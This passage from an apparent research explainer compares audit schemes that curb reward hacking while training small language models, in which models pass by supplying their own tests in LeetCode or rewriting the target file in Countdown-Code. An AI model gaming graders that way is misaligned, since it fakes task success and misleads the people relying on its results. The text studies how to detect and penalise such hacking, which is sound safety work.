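| Not caught | 3.5 | +2.25 | −0.75 |
| Caught, ordinary failure reward | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Caught, reflected penalty | −2.5 | −2.25 | +0.75 |

The penalty also makes the twelve failures more likely, although they are wrong too. This side effect is smaller in a group with correct solutions. If two of the four passes are correct and two are hacks, the audit gives the correct solutions an advantage of +3, the hacks −3, and the failures zero.

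### Results in two small environments

Li and colleagues tested the method in two environments that other researchers had built to study reward hacking. In the LeetCode environment, a 4-billion-parameter model solves programming problems, but the grader accepts answers that pass tests the model supplied. The problem's real tests serve as the strong check. In Countdown-Code, a 3-billion-parameter model combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that must equal a target. It also writes the file that records the target, so it can pass by changing the target. The strong check uses the original numbers and target.

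Each experiment started with a model that already hacked in about a quarter of its attempts and ran for 40 steps. The table shows hacking in the last ten steps. The LeetCode rows give the range over three runs, and the Countdown-Code rows come from one run each. The last column compares accuracy on new problems with that of the fewest-passes method.

| Environment | Passes checked | Late hacking | Strong checks used | Difference in accuracy |
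|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode | Groups with fewest passes first | 0.00–0.16% | 1,314–1,385 | – |
| LeetCode | Groups in random order | 36.33–51.68% | 2,451–2,714 | −1.5 to +1.3 points |
| Countdown-Code | Groups with fewest passes first | 0.08% | 1,403 | – |
| Countdown-Code | Groups in random order | 50.12% | 2,368 | −5.3 points |
| Countdown-Code | Every pass | 0.12% | 5,089 | +2.1 points |

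Auditing groups in random order, with the same penalty and fraction of passes, failed to stop hacking in either environment. It also used more strong checks because the number of passes stayed high. Checking individual passes at random in LeetCode did no better, with late hacking of 45.62% to 55.78%. In two further Countdown-Code runs, checking every pass gave about the same accuracy as the fewest-passes method in one run and was 2.2 points lower in the other.

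Hacking didn't lower accuracy in LeetCode, probably because a model can supply its own tests and still solve the problem honestly. Under random group audits, the models supplied their own tests in 84% to 95% of late attempts, including nearly all the correct ones. The shortcut mattered only when the honest solution failed. On the easiest third of one set of new problems, the models supplied their own tests in 98.60% of attempts, but only 1.90% counted as hacks, so the hack rate can be low even when models use the shortcut almost every time. Hacking did lower accuracy in Countdown-Code, where a model that changes the target no longer has to solve the original puzzle.

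The size of the penalty mattered as much as the choice of groups. In a LeetCode run that audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step, late hacking was 46.37% with the ordinary failure reward and 0.04% with the reflected penalty. With the ordinary failure reward, three runs that checked every pass still ended with 21.09%, 1.37% and 8.36% hacking, while the reflected penalty eliminated it in all three.

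The budget can also be too small. When Li and colleagues checked only 10% of the passes in LeetCode, the method failed in two runs, with late hacking of 40.2% and 45.0%. At 20%, it succeeded in both. To judge whether a budget would be enough, they sampled about 1,000 problems before training and added up the advantages that hacks would receive after the audits. If the total was negative, they predicted that hacking would nearly disappear. The prediction was right in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded it beforehand.

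### Correct on average, but noisy

Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman took a different approach to limited audits in *Audit the group, not the patch*, an October 2026 blog post. Li and colleagues describe it as a study of fixed attempts at software tasks, with no training. Its correction method audits randomly chosen groups and scales up the resulting change in advantage to make up for the groups it skips, so that on average the update equals the one from auditing every group.

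In the example with four hacks, suppose the chance of an audit is one in three. The full audit would change each hack's advantage from +2.25 to −2.25, a drop of 4.5. The correction triples the drop, so an audited hack gets 2.25 − 13.5 = −11.25 and an unaudited one keeps +2.25. The average is −2.25, as intended, but individual updates vary widely.

Li and colleagues trained models with this correction. In Countdown-Code, it reduced late hacking to between 0.35% and 2.19% across three runs, but accuracy on new problems was 8.0 to 11.5 points lower than with the fewest-passes method. Since a full audit did about as well as that method, the average update can't explain the lower accuracy. In one run, giving groups with fewer passes a higher chance of an audit recovered most of the lost accuracy. So both the noise and the choice of groups seem to matter, though the experiments don't fully separate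 their effects.

Sakib and colleagues favoured groups with more passes because checking those made their estimates more precise, whereas Li and colleagues favour groups with fewer passes because hacks there have more influence on training. The best way to estimate the error in a set of rewards may therefore be a poor way to stop an agent from learning to exploit that error.

### Applying audits to repositories

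Lu and colleagues also tested the fewest-passes method in their small repositories. With strong checks on 30% of the passes, hacking averaged 0.17% during training and Pass@8 on new tasks was 40.00%. The audits used 12,160 strong checks. This run began before hacking had spread, so the method has now been shown both to prevent hacking and to reduce it after it has spread, though only in models of 3 or 4 billion parameters.

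In all these environments, the strong check was easy to run and nearly always right. For a real repository, the obvious choice of strong check is the project's full test suite. But the PatchDiff study showed that even full suites miss many patches that behave differently from the official fix. Any wrong patch among them would escape the audit and keep its reward. Li and colleagues acknowledge that training could then push the agent towards the mistakes that the strong check misses.
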